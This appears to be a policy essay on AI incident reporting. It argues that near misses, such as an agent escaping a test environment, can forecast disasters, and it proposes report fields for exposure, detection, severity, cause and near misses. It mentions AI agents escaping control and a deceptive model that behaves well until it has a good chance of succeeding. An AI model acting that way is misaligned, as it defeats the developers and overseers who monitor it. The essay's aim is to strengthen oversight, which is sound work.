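Catastrophes are rare, so researchers can study near misses, which are much more common. The case for doing this is strongest when a near miss and a disaster have the same cause. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident helped bring about NASA's reporting system.

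An AI agent that escapes a test environment but does little damage is a near miss of this kind. It has already completed some of the steps that a much more dangerous escape would require. Forecasters could learn from the incident which safeguards failed, how long the developer took to notice and what stopped the agent.

Small incidents can also be misleading if they have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Preventing falls and cuts had done little to prevent explosions. Similarly, a developer could greatly reduce the number of harmful answers its chatbot gives without making its agents less likely to escape control.

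Some AI disasters might not be preceded by near misses. A model skilled at deceiving its developer would behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, so its clean record would be misleading. Near-miss reports should be more informative about attacks by people and accidents caused by unreliable models, because near misses are more likely to precede those.

Even when near misses and disasters have the same causes, forecasters need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster. Suppose developers report 12 near misses of one type in a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 1%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 72%. Forecasters can't tell from the count which is right. The count is more useful for judging changes in risk. If near misses of the same type per hour of agent work double while detection and safeguards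 stay the same, the risk per hour has probably about doubled too. This inference is weaker when models become more capable, because an escape that was harmless last year could be much worse if the model is better at hacking.

### Fields for an AI incident report

The experience with crashes, software flaws and aviation suggests five additions to AI incident reports.

| Field | What developers would report | What outsiders could do with it |
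|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours of agent work, with internal use and customer use separate | Calculate rates |
| Detection method | How each incident came to light, and how well monitoring performs in tests | Distinguish more incidents from better monitoring |
| Severity | Harm on a fixed scale that includes "none" | Track serious incidents separately |
| Cause | Which safeguards failed, chosen from a fixed list, with room for explanation | Judge whether similar incidents are likely |
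| Near misses | Events in which luck or one last safeguard prevented serious harm | See a trend before anyone is hurt |

Data on exposure, meaning the amount of use, would probably add the most for the least effort, since developers already measure use to bill customers. The unit matters because a developer could lower its apparent incident rate by including a lot of harmless activity. If agents have 12 incidents in 60 million hours of work, the rate is 0.2 per million hours. If the developer adds 240 million hours of ordinary chat to the denominator, the rate falls to 0.04.

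Detection is harder to measure, but developers have at least two ways to estimate it. They can plant test incidents and report how many their monitoring catches. They can also compare two methods of finding real incidents. Suppose automated monitoring finds 40 incidents and human reviewers separately find 25, ten of which monitoring also found. This suggests that monitoring catches 10/25, or 40%, of all incidents, so the total is about 40/0.4 = 100. The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious incidents, they will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

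With these two fields, an outsider could have avoided the mistake in the example at the start. Thirty reports at 30% detection and 60 at 60% both imply 100 incidents. If the developer expected to detect 90% the next year, the outsider should forecast 90 reports, and a much higher count would suggest that the developer's agents had become more dangerous.

A severity scale can help outsiders estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) assumes that mild crashes are more common than severe ones but less likely to be reported. It uses the reported crashes to estimate how many are missing, and puts the unreported share at about 77% for rear-end crashes that damage only property. The same approach might work for AI agents' minor errors, but extrapolating from those to catastrophes would be risky because catastrophes may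 have different causes.

Near misses need to be defined narrowly to keep the number of reports manageable. NHTSA, which already expects more than 9,500 crash reports and updates a year, decided against requiring near-miss reports partly because of the burden on companies. An AI developer could have far more to report, since its filters may block millions of dangerous requests. Most of those are not near misses, because a safeguard worked as intended and others were in place in case it failed. A developer could report the total number of blocked requests and file individual reports only for events in which several safeguards failed.
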